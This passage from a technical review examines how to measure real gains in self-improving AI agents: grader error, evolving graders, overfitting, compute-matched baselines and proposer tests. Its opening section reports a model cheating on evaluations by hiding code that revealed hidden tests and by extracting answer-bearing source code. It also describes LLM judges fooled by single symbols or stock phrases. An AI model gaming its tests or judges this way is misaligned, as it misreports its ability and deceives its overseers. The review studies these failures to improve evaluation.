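An agent can also pass a sound test by breaking the rules. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, observed this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

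METR reports its results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
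| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheating attempts as failures may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding those attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

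The same choice can decide whether a loop accepts a candidate. Suppose the candidate passes 34 of 60 tasks, four of them by cheating, and the incumbent passes 30 honestly. The candidate leads by four tasks if the cheats count as successes and ties if they count as failures. Discarding the four tasks also gives a tie if the incumbent failed them all. If the incumbent solved them all, discarding them gives the candidate a lead of 7 percentage points, so cheating on tasks that the incumbent could do would help the candidate win.

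METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats. A self-improving agent edits both, so its cheating rate could rise even if no edit mentions the grader. Zhang and colleagues saw a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine satisfy a check without doing the intended work. A team therefore needs to decide how to score such attempts before the run starts, and to read a sample of the attempts that passed.

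### Model judges

Many tasks have no tests to run, so a language model has to judge the answers. The error rates of these judges vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* contrasts the lenient judge described above with AceMath-7B-RM, which passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but failed 39.2% of right ones. An agent would have much more room to exploit the lenient judge, but both judges would make a real gain look considerably smaller.

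Some judges are also easy to fool. Llama-3-70B accepted as correct an average of 80.6% of answers that contained only a single symbol or a stock phrase for introducing a line of reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. All four models are old, and newer ones may resist these particular tricks. However, an agent that rewrites its own output format for many rounds could find others by accident, and the loop would keep them.

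Adding judges helps less than it would if they were independent, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. The review reports that nine frontier judges together provide about as much information as two independent ones.

If a team knows a judge's error rates from a set of human-graded answers, it can reverse the formula from the start of this section:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p-f}{1-m-f}.$$

The correction divides the noise in the score by the same factor. For the judge with a factor of 0.50, a standard error of 6.4 points becomes nearly 13, before allowing for uncertainty in $f$ and $m$. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the factor is small. It also points out that using one set of error rates for several models assumes the judge has the same error rates for all of them.

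A candidate that exploits the judge breaks that assumption. In the earlier example, $f$ rose from 2% to 12% and the score rose from 39.2% to 45.2%. Correcting both scores with the incumbent's error rates would give 40% and 46.5%, increasing the false gain from 6 points to 6.5. The correction works only if people grade some of the candidate's own answers.

Checking the passes is the easiest first step. With 60 tasks, the candidate in this example would pass about 27, about four of them wrongly, compared with fewer than one wrong pass for the incumbent. Checking only the failures that a judge reports is much less useful. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored agents handling customer transactions and found that it caught about a fifth of known failure patterns. If such a judge reports no failures, no formula can recover the true failure rate.

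### Graders that change with the agent

A fixed grader can also become useless as the agent improves, because every candidate eventually gets the same score. To address this, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the grader evolve too. It divides a run into epochs and uses one frozen grader to score all the agents within each epoch. Meanwhile, the search writes new graders and tests them on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels. The grader with the best anchor score at the end of the epoch scores the agents in the next one.

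The anchor score is a cautious estimate of the grader's accuracy. With $S$ correct verdicts and $F$ errors, it is a low percentile, such as the 5th, of the distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(1+S,1+F)$. A grader that is right on 45 of 50 examples would score about 80%, not 90%. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the truth, the new grader can be at most $2\eta$ less accurate than the old one, so an error of 4 percentage points allows a loss of up to 8 points.

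The system then erases every score that depended on the old grader. An experiment with paper-writing agents illustrates why. Four graders reviewed papers by two writers, one produced by a search with a fixed grader and the other by a search of similar cost with evolving graders. The table shows the share of papers each grader accepted.

| Grader | Writer from fixed-grader search | Writer from evolving-grader search |
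|---|---|---|
| Sakana's prompted reviewer | 1% | 2% |
| Reviewer from a DGM-style search | 12% | 43% |
| Reviewer from an HGM-style search | 64% | 81% |
| Reviewer evolved to be strict on AI text | 10% | 29% |

The first writer's acceptance rate ranges from 1% to 64%, depending on the reviewer. If a loop replaced the third reviewer with the fourth but kept its old scores, the second writer would seem far worse than the first, at 29% against 64%. Yet each reviewer accepts more of the second writer's papers than the first's. In a control run that kept the old scores, a new grader barely changed the agents' ranking.

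Scores from different graders are comparable only through a common reference. The loop can have the new grader score saved outputs from old agents, as Iacob and colleagues do whenever the search returns to an earlier version. For roles with labelled examples, such as the graders themselves, the loop can compare scores on that anchor. The paper-writing agent has no anchor, so the team could identify only the best writer of each epoch and had to compare those writers afterwards with a fixed panel. Repaired benchmarks need the same precaution, because an unchanged agent tested first on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and later on version 2.1 could appear to gain 12 points.

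A grader that is accurate on the anchor can still grade the agent's own work inaccurately. The reviewer that accepted 64% and 81% of the papers in the table accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues rewarded later reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and agreed with 80% of the human decisions in the anchor. But no person had judged the AI-written papers, so the reviewer may now be too harsh on them or still too lenient.

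It is also uncertain how much the evolving graders improved the agents. On average, the panel's four reviewers accepted 38.8% of the second writer's papers and 21.8% of the first's, and the advantage remains if we leave out the strict reviewer from the team's own search. But the fixed-grader search relied on Sakana's reviewer, which accepted only 1% of the final writer's papers and so probably gave the search very little to learn from. A better fixed grader might have closed some of the gap.

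On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with its own tests, adding an evolving code reviewer raised the pass rate on unseen tasks from 75.0% to 82.1%. The reported percentages all match whole numbers out of 112, which suggests that the agent with the reviewer passed eight more attempts. If the two agents disagree on a fifth of the attempts, that difference is about 1.7 standard errors. Both agents were graded with the same tests, so a change of grader cannot explain the difference.

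The anchor prevents the graders from drifting, but Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that it also limits their method because it can reward only the qualities that its labels already measure.

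## Do the gains survive new tasks and a comparison at equal compute?

Even if the grader is sound and repeated attempts confirm that the candidate solves 34 of the 60 tasks on average while the incumbent solves 30, the candidate may be no better in general. The edits may contain facts and habits that help only with those 60 tasks. Or the gain may come from extra compute, because either the search or the new version made many attempts at each task. Testing both versions on new tasks checks the first explanation, and comparing them at equal compute checks the second.

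### What extra attempts achieve on their own

Two common measures treat repeated attempts differently. For $n$ tasks with $k$ attempts each, let $r_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt $j$ at task $i$ passes and 0 if it fails. Then

$$\text{pass@1}=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}r_{ij},\qquad \text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j r_{ij}.$$

Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@k is the share of tasks that at least one of $k$ attempts solves. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, so its pass@5 can be far above its pass@1 with no change to the agent. A user benefits from the extra attempts only if something, such as a set of tests, can identify the successful one.

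A self-improvement loop that runs for five rounds on 60 tasks makes 300 attempts, enough for the starting agent to try each task five times. A matched-budget baseline gives the unchanged agent the same number of attempts and the same feedback as the loop. If the loop does no better than this baseline, its edits achieved no more on those tasks than repetition would have.

Comparing a harness search with repeated sampling at equal compute can understate the value of the search, because repeated sampling needs extra attempts on every new task, while the search runs once and its result can be reused. If a search takes 300 attempts and the harness then handles 10,000 tasks with one attempt each, the search adds 3% to the total number of attempts. A loop that does worse than repeated sampling at equal compute can therefore still be worth running, provided its harness helps on unseen tasks.

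### Four ways to spend five attempts

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of using the same budget of five attempts per task on the 89 tasks of the repaired Terminal-Bench. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method started from a harness that gave the model only a command line.

Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts. Sequential refinement also makes five, but the agent reads a summary of its previous attempt before starting the next. Harness evolution attempts every task once per round and then revises a single harness shared by all tasks, while harness scaling revises a separate one for each task. For harness evolution, the team used AHE, one of the methods in Zeng and colleagues' study, but switched off the component that looks up harnesses other people have built for the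 benchmark.

In the first experiment, no method had access to test results. In parallel sampling, the model chose among its own five answers, and the sequential methods submitted their last attempt or used their latest harness. In the second experiment, the benchmark's tests provided feedback and identified successful attempts. The table shows success rates averaged over the three models and two runs.

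| Method | No tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Without tests, parallel sampling improved all three models, while harness evolution averaged 0.8 points below the starting agent. If these models are about as noisy as the ones Zeng and colleagues ran on Terminal-Bench, the difference between two averages in the table has a standard error of nearly 2 points. Parallel sampling's 4.9-point lead over harness evolution is then fairly secure, but harness evolution's 0.8-point loss could be noise. Its largest loss on a single model, from 75.3% to 69.7% with GPT-5.4, is also less than two standard errors, because the standard error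 is larger for one model than for the average.

The pass@1 column exaggerates the advantage of parallel sampling. Parallel sampling uses the tests to pick a successful attempt out of five whenever there is one, so its pass@1 is effectively a pass@5, while harness evolution's 69.7% comes from one attempt per task. The pass@5 column is a fairer comparison, and it reduces parallel sampling's lead from 12 points to 3. Five attempts with changing harnesses solved slightly fewer tasks than five attempts with the original one. The evolved harness itself raised pass@1 from 67.6% to 69.7%, barely more than one standard error.

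Wang and colleagues also doubled the budget to ten attempts with Claude Opus 4.6. Harness evolution then solved 86.5% of tasks at least once, compared with 88.7% for parallel sampling. Harness scaling reached 94.4% and sequential refinement 93.1%, a difference well within the noise. The researchers did not count writing the edits towards the budget, which slightly favours the two harness methods.

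### New tasks from the same benchmark

To test whether an evolved harness helps on unseen tasks, Wang and colleagues divided the 89 tasks into 45 for evolution, 10 for choosing the best harness, and 34 for the final test. The test score rose by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same with GPT-5.4, and fell by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The average gain was 0.0 points. With ten rounds and Claude Opus 4.6, the gain was −0.3 points.

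Each model made 68 attempts, two on each of 34 tasks, so each of these changes amounts to about one attempt. Under the task and attempt variances assumed in the second section, this test has 80% power to detect a true gain of about 16 points for a single model, or about 10 points for the average of three models. The 95% interval for the average gain runs from roughly −7 to +7 points. A large general improvement is therefore unlikely, but the results are compatible with the 3.4-point margin typical of published methods and with most of the 4-to-8-point gains that Darzi and colleagues measured on held-out tasks. Detecting a 3.4-point gain with this design would take about 340 test tasks, nearly four times the number in the whole benchmark.

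The selection step may also have discarded a good harness. When two harnesses disagree on a fifth of tasks, the measured difference between them on 10 tasks has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so choosing on that basis is close to choosing at random.

Wang and colleagues conclude that harness evolution overfits the tasks it uses. The scores support this only weakly, because the gain was small to begin with. The harness added 2.1 points to pass@1 on the tasks used for evolution and nothing on new tasks. The noise in both numbers is larger than the difference between them.

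The edits are better evidence, at least for harness scaling. For one task, the edited prompt gave the exact version of a proof assistant to install. For another, it listed the fields and settings of the dataset whose tokens the agent had to count. Such notes can turn a failure into a pass on that task but are useless on any other. The shared harness received more general advice, such as to produce output early and to copy fragile files before changing them. A capable model may already do these things, which would explain why the advice added so little.

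### Games that reward a better harness

Terminal-Bench may be poorly suited to measuring harness gains, because a command line is enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve. Wang and colleagues therefore compared sequential refinement with harness scaling on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which the models found much harder. These small visual games come without instructions, so the agent has to work out both the rules and the goal. The comparison allowed 2,000 actions per game. Both methods started from VISTA, a harness designed for these games, with its memory switched off. Harness scaling could then either restore and edit the memory alone, or also write its own skills, tools and automatic rules.

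| Method | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential refinement, fixed harness | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Harness scaling, memory only | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Harness scaling, full harness | 77.5 | 38.2 |

With the full harness, the score rose in 19 games and fell in 4 with Claude Opus 4.8, and rose in 18 and fell in 6 with GPT-5.6 Terra. A two-sided sign test gives p-values of 0.003 and 0.02, so luck is an unlikely explanation for either result. The scoring makes the gains look larger than they are, because each level's score is the square of the ratio between a human's number of actions and the agent's, so halving the agent's actions quadruples the score. Average scores rose by about 80%, while completed levels rose by a little under 40%. Claude went from 4.5 to 6.2 of an average 7.3 levels, and GPT-5.6 Terra went from 3.5 to 4.8.

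The game tr87 shows how a tool can help. GPT-5.6 Terra had to match small symbols but misread their size. With memory alone, it filled its notes with combinations it had ruled out and completed one level in 1,415 actions. With the full harness, it wrote a short program that read each symbol's pixels exactly and compared the symbols under rotation and reflection. It completed all six levels in 256 actions. Across the 25 games, Claude wrote about 11 tools per game and GPT-5.6 Terra about 20, and each tool ran about ten times on average.

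These comparisons equalize the number of game actions, not total compute. Running a tool or thinking for longer uses no actions, and the agents with a full harness ran their tools 132 to 197 times per game. Part of the gain may also come from being able to run custom code, whether or not the agent saves it for later.

The second test avoided the first problem by giving both methods the same 12 hours, including time spent editing the harness. It used five games from EdgeBench, including NetHack and a theme park management game. In each, the agent writes a program to play the game and improves it using the scores it gets. Over two runs, harness scaling raised the average of the best scores from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. It won 7 of the 10 comparisons, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in six. The evidence is weaker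 than for ARC-AGI-3, although the 17-point gain on NetHack with Claude is large.

In both benchmarks, the agent adapts its harness to one game and is scored on that same game. Adapting to a single task is a legitimate goal when the task is long and matters enough to justify the effort, and the ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence that harness edits can achieve this. But scores on the same game do not show whether tools written for one game help with another.

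### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

The founding work contains some evidence that the gains transfer. Zhang and colleagues report that features the Darwin Gödel Machine discovered also helped with other models, benchmarks and tasks. Their agent also gained an estimated 14 points on the Polyglot tasks that were not used for selection, which it would not have done if it had only memorised the selection tasks. Its better file-editing tools should help with almost any programming task.

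A later comparison is less favourable. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* reran the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines from a common starting agent on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, then froze the final agents and tested them on subsets of SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. Five of the paper's authors also worked on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, so they had little reason to run that baseline badly. ELITE, the third system in the table, is the paper's own system. The table gives gains over the starting agent in percentage points.

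| System | DeepSeek: Pro | DeepSeek: Verified | DeepSeek: Polyglot | Qwen: Pro | Qwen: Verified | Qwen: Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 26.7 | −0.7 | −1.3 | 16.7 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 28.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| ELITE | 25.6 | 9.3 | 5.3 | 12.3 | 8.7 | 11.3 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where each system ran three times, the two older systems gained over 25 points on the tasks they tuned on but nothing on the other benchmarks. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, they gained between 0 and 8 points on the other benchmarks, but each result comes from a single run on about 50 tasks. These newer models solved about half to two-thirds of the transfer tasks before any evolution, compared with 20% for the original Darwin Gödel Machine agent on SWE-bench, so they may have had fewer general weaknesses left to fix.

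### A loop that never scores its candidates

ELITE shows that a drop from one benchmark to another is not always a sign of overfitting. Its improvement loop uses no benchmark scores and no records of candidates attempting tasks. In each of ten generations, the model reads the agent's source code, proposes seven improvements, and implements each one separately, starting from the same parent. Simple checks then remove versions that do not compile, do not import or lack the required functions. The model compares the remaining versions, decides which changes are compatible, and rewrites those changes as one new agent. If that agent passes stricter checks, it becomes the next parent.

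ELITE had therefore not been tuned on any of the three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, so no lucky score can inflate the result. It still gained 25.6 points on Pro, nearly as much as the systems that tuned on those tasks, but only 9.3 on Verified and 5.3 on Polyglot. The starting agent evidently had weaknesses that mattered more on Pro, so much of the older systems' drop between benchmarks would probably have occurred without overfitting. Comparing systems on the same new tasks is more useful. ELITE beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by 10 points on Verified (about 2.5 standard errors) and by 6.7 points on Polyglot (about 1.7 standard errors).

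One variant of ELITE isolates the effect of scoring by generating the same kinds of candidates but keeping the one with the highest score on 30 Pro tasks. This raised the Pro result from 85.6% to 91.7%, while Verified fell from 73.3% to 70.0% and Polyglot from 69.3% to 62.0%. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but the variant ran only once, and chance could easily account for the drop on Verified.

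ELITE's combined gain on the two transfer benchmarks is about two standard errors with DeepSeek and nearly three with Qwen, assuming each starting agent was evaluated once. ELITE also used much less compute than the methods it was compared with. An average DeepSeek run cost about \$8 and used 80 million tokens, compared with \$45 and 2.9 billion tokens for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

These costs cover only evolution, so higher token use per task could still explain part of the gain. In one run, ELITE added a step in which the agent reviews and corrects its finished patch. A matched-budget test would let the starting agent use as many tokens per task as the evolved one, for example on a second attempt.

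Most of the improvement also came early. The team later tested the seven candidates from the first successful generation of a DeepSeek run. The starting agent had solved 60.0% of the Pro tasks, and six of the candidates solved between 76.7% and 83.3%. The seventh was almost completely broken and solved 3.3%. The first accepted agent solved 81.7%, and the remaining generations added 5 points. It seems that almost any competent edit helped a weak starting agent and that the loop contributed much less. But when ELITE started from mini-swe-agent, an established human-designed harness, with Claude Opus 5.5, it still gained 11.7 points on Pro, 8.0 on Verified and 6.0 on Polyglot in a single run.

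### What learning theory guarantees

Learning theory gives a general condition for when success on a sample carries over to new cases. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, apply it to agents that modify themselves. They treat each version of the agent as a predictor, a rule that assigns an output to every input, and consider the set $\mathcal{G}$ of all predictors the agent could reach by modifying itself. Whether success carries over depends on the capacity of this set, measured by its VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples for which the set contains a predictor for every possible combination of yes-or-no labels.

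According to their main theorem, learning with a guarantee that holds for every possible data distribution is possible if and only if

$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G})\le K\quad\text{for some finite }K.$$

Their example is a learner that separates points on a line using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 59 can match any labels on 60 different points, even random ones. A fixed amount of data can guarantee success on new points if the degree has a cap, but not if the learner can raise the degree whenever this improves the fit, because it can then always match its data perfectly.

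Wang, Dorchen and Jin turn this into an acceptance rule with two conditions. The candidate must belong to a family that the team fixed in advance, with capacity at most $K$, and its error on $n$ validation tasks must fall by at least $2\varepsilon$ plus a chosen margin, where

$$\varepsilon\approx c\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The constant $c$ does not depend on the problem, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. Because this limit covers the whole family at once, the loop can reuse the same validation tasks in every round.

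The rule is unusable with 60 tasks. Even with $K=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $c=1$, a candidate would have to cut its error by more than 50 percentage points, and a real harness has a far larger capacity. If a harness can contain up to 10,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, the number of possible harnesses is finite, and with a deterministic model their VC dimension is at most about 66,000. The theorem's condition therefore holds, but with $K$ at this bound, the formula requires more than 25 million tasks to bring $\varepsilon$ down to 5 points.

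Real agents may generalise much better than such a worst-case bound implies, just as large neural networks do. Even an unlimited set of reachable agents would not prove that a particular agent had overfitted. The theorem concerns what a self-modifying process can guarantee for all distributions, but a 60-task evaluation measures one finished agent on one population of tasks. If those 60 tasks are new, we can use the ordinary confidence intervals from the second section without knowing $K$.

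### Measuring the gain when nothing improves

A team can measure, rather than derive, how large a false gain could be by running the whole procedure on something that cannot improve. Xu, Yan and colleagues did this in *Phantom Gains* (2026) for self-training, which changes a model's weights. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds and ran the same evaluation on an untrained copy. Any improvement in the copy had to be an artefact, so its results served as a measured null.

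One study examined the popular claim that self-training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. The usual test counts a problem as newly reachable if the original model fails it in every one of, say, 128 attempts and the trained model solves it at least once in another 128. But a model can pass this test without any training, because it may solve the problem by chance in the second set of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has about a 53% chance of failing all of the first 128, and if it does, it still has a 47% chance of solving the problem in the next 128. In one comparison, an untrained copy of the original model solved 7 of 25 AIME problems (28%) that the original had failed in every attempt.

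Requiring two successes seemed to fix this, because each of the seven problems had been solved exactly once. Xu and colleagues had 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model, which form 110 ordered before-and-after pairs. Across those pairs, the stricter test still gave a false rate of 5.8%, slightly above the 4.8% they had measured for one of the self-trained models. A null comparison also has to be repeated, and four evaluations were too few for a stable estimate.

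They therefore pooled the 11 evaluations into a baseline with 1,408 attempts per problem. They compared each trained model with this baseline on each problem, correcting for testing many problems. When they treated each evaluation of the untrained model in turn as the "after" result, they found no false improvements.

Some gains remained. Xu and colleagues had also trained the model on answers from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, to check that the method could detect real learning. This improved 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, while three forms of self-training improved none to two of them. For the 10 problems the original model never solved, the difference was too small to be conclusive. On a separate set of 1,163 problems of intermediate difficulty, models trained with two forms of self-training no longer solved 106 and 88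 problems that the model had previously solved, compared with a median of 8 for the untrained copy. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the run with 106 losses.

These results come from one model family and a short period of training, and they do not show how a harness edit would behave. The method carries over more easily. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) proposes a null control for whole self-improvement loops, in which the loop runs as usual but receives shuffled feedback or proposals that cannot help. For a greedy loop in which every version is equally good and the errors are independent, the expected number of accepted changes after $N$ proposals is

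$$\sum_{i=2}^{N+1}\frac{1}{i},$$

because the $i$-th score has a chance of $1/i$ of being the highest so far. With 25 useless proposals, the loop accepts 2.9 of them on average. If each score has the 4.3 points of evaluation noise estimated earlier for 60 tasks, the final version appears about 8.5 points better than the starting agent, while the expected gain on new tasks is zero.

A real loop breaks these assumptions. It may keep an archive, discard weak candidates early or give promising ones more tasks. A null run automatically includes the effects of these choices, but it costs as much as the original experiment, about \$22,000 for a run like that of the Darwin Gödel Machine, and gives only one estimate of the false gain.

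## Has the agent become better at improving itself?

If the candidate keeps its lead on new tasks and at equal compute, it is better at fixing bugs. It may still be no better at the task that produced it, writing useful changes to an agent. We call the first skill solving ability and the second improving ability. Progress can compound only if improving ability rises, so that later versions write better changes than earlier ones.

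A coding agent's skill at its tasks overlaps with its skill at improving itself, because editing its own code is a coding task. Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine on the assumption that a higher score on coding benchmarks means a greater ability to self-improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, argues that this assumption is unlikely to hold outside coding. An agent that learned to write better poetry would not necessarily get better at modifying its own code. Even within coding the skills differ somewhat, because a bug report describes what is wrong, while a self-improving agent has to work out for itself what it lacks.

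### What a rising score leaves open

An agent's score can rise steadily even if the proposer never changes. Suppose one in five of the proposer's edits adds 3 points, and the loop keeps those edits and rejects the rest. After 30 rounds, the agent will have gained 18 points on average.

The curve can even accelerate. *Mendel Gödel Machine* contains a simple model in which an agent has $L$ components, $d$ of them faulty, and each task needs $k$ components to work. *Mendel Gödel Machine* gives the chance of solving a task as

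$$P=\left(\frac{L-d}{L}\right)^k.$$

An agent with 20 components, 10 of them faulty, solves 6% of tasks if each task needs 4 components. If a proposer that never changes repairs one component per round, the first repair adds 3 percentage points and the tenth adds more than 18, because a repair helps more when more of the other components already work.

A flattening curve is just as hard to interpret, because the easy changes run out and an agent may improve more slowly even while writing better edits than before.

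### A direct test

To measure improving ability, a team can take the proposers from an early and a late version and freeze both. Each then gets the same starting agent $A_0$, the same language model, the same budget and tasks that neither has seen. Each runs a complete search, and the team scores the final agent, $A_P$, on held-out tasks. The improving ability of proposer $P$ is the expected gain

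$$G(P)=E[Q(A_P)]-Q(A_0),$$

where $Q$ is true quality. If the late proposer's gain is larger, improving ability has risen, at least for that starting agent. A proposer might be good at repairing a weak agent and of little use to a strong one, so it is worth trying more than one starting agent.

Each search yields only one observation of $G$, however thoroughly the team tests the final agent, so the ability to self-improve is the most expensive property to test. Detecting a 3.4-point difference on Terminal-Bench required 23 runs per method, and the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about \$22,000 per run. At those rates, comparing two proposers would cost about \$1 million.

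A fixed-proposer control takes less compute. It compares a loop in which each new version writes the next changes with one in which the starting version writes all of them. If the first loop produces a better agent, updating the proposer probably helped. But the control still needs repeated runs, and it does not show whether the later proposers would do better on a new problem.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed proposer

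Zhang and colleagues included this control, along with a greedy version of the system that updates the proposer but always extends the highest-scoring agent.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Candidates that could still edit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
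| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |

The fixed proposer in the second row raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 39.0%, a gain nearly two-thirds as large as the full system's.

The remaining 11 points are weak evidence that the proposer improved. The SWE-bench comparison uses only one run of each version, so it gives no estimate of the variation between runs. For Polyglot, the paper reports three runs of the full system, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but only one score for the version with the fixed proposer. If both versions vary equally from run to run, the 12.7-point gap has a two-sided p-value of about 0.04. The Polyglot result is therefore the stronger of the two, although it relies on a standard deviation estimated from three runs.

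The greedy version's proposer also changed during the run, yet that version did little better than the one with a fixed proposer. An updated proposer may therefore help only when combined with a good search rule, or the differences of about 10 points may be partly due to luck.

The last column comes closer to measuring the ability to improve, because it shows how often an edit leaves a working agent. The percentages correspond to 41 working agents for the full system and 26 for the fixed proposer, out of 80 candidates each. That difference would be about 2.4 standard errors if the candidates were independent, but they are not fully independent, since many descend from the same parent. The version with no archive also produced 26 working agents, even though its proposer kept changing, so the share of working agents depends on which agent the system edits as well as which agent does the editing.

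The control also tests only part of the proposer. In every version, o1 decided what to change, and the coding agent only carried out the plan. At most, the results show that later agents became better at implementing another model's suggestions for improving them.

### Testing the proposer on a new problem

*Hyperagents* removes that restriction. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which solves the tasks, and a meta agent, which proposes changes to the whole program, including itself. The meta agent cannot change how candidates are scored or, in the main experiments, how parents are chosen.

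Zhang and colleagues define a measure of improving ability called improvement@k, or imp@k. A frozen meta agent $M$ starts from task agent $A$ and generates up to $k$ new task agents. A validation set picks the best of them, $A^*$, and a separate test set gives the gain:

$$\text{imp@}k=\text{score}(A^*)-\text{score}(A).$$

The team first evolved hyperagents for 100 iterations on two jobs, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and designing rewards for a simulated robot. They then ran the hyperagents for 50 iterations on a third job, grading solutions to mathematics Olympiad problems, with the meta agent frozen. To find out which part produced the benefit, they also transferred the task agent and the meta agent separately. The table shows the gains in percentage points over five runs.

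| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0 | 0 to 13 |
| Initial | Evolved | 10 | 0 to 56 |
| Evolved | Initial | 62 | 55 to 66 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 63 | 54 to 63 |

Comparing the first and third rows amounts to the direct test described above, since an early and a late proposer get the same starting agent, budget and new tasks. The result is very unlikely to be luck. With only five runs, a standard bootstrap interval for the median extends from the lowest result to the highest, so these intervals imply that every run with the evolved meta agent beat every run with the initial one. If the two were equally good, the chance of complete separation in either direction would be 1 in 126.

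The same experiment shows that agents can get better at solving tasks without getting better at improving themselves. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the team had customised by hand reached 59.0% on paper review. When they moved its agents to mathematics grading, the median gain over 50 iterations was zero. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the customised instructions behind the paper-review result did not move with the agents.

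It is harder to judge how much the evolved meta agent had learned, because the starting point was so poor. The initial meta agent's instruction was a single sentence telling it to modify any part of the codebase. The initial task agent scored 0% on mathematics grading because its answers were in the wrong format, so the score doesn't measure its ability to grade. It had failed at paper review for the same reason, so the evolved meta agents came from runs that had already overcome a formatting problem. Some of the 62 points may come from having learned to fix that problem, and the rest may come from more general habits. The evolved programs kept a record of scores across versions and notes on which changes had worked.

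The gains were much smaller when the starting agent was competent. An evolved meta agent that started from ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader, raised the test score from 67.0% to 70.0% after 200 iterations. Accuracy on the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used during the search, rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. These figures do not show that evolution made the meta agent better at improving a good grader, because there was no run in which the initial meta agent started from ProofAutoGrader.

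There is also little sign of acceleration. When the hyperagents could keep modifying themselves for 200 iterations, those that started from evolved agents reached a median of 64.0%, and those that started from the initial agent reached 61.0%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the evolved agents had already had 100 iterations on other jobs. Evolved agents with a frozen meta agent had reached 63.0% after 50 iterations. Earlier self-improvement gave the agents a head start, but four times as many iterations and the freedom to keep changing the meta agent added only about one point. The scores were close to ProofAutoGrader's, so the model's own limit may have hidden a further advantage. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

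Hyperagents, which have an editable meta agent, were about as good as the Darwin Gödel Machine at improving a coding agent, so making the meta agent editable brought no clear benefit on coding tasks. Over five runs on the 50 Polyglot tasks, hyperagents' score rose from 14.0% to a median of 34.0%, with a best run of 38.0%. The Darwin Gödel Machine averaged 40.7% over three runs. On the whole benchmark, hyperagents gained 18.3 points and the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 16.5.

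### Judging a version by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates improving ability during the search itself, without extra runs. Its measure, clade metaproductivity, scores a version by the performance of its clade, meaning the version and all its descendants. For version $a$ with clade $C(a)$, the search adds up the tasks solved and failed:

$$n_s^C(a)=\sum_{a'\in C(a)}n_s(a'),\qquad n_f^C(a)=\sum_{a'\in C(a)}n_f(a').$$

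To choose which version to modify next, it draws a random number for each one from

$$\mathrm{Beta}\big(\kappa(1+n_s^C),\,\kappa(1+n_f^C)\big)$$

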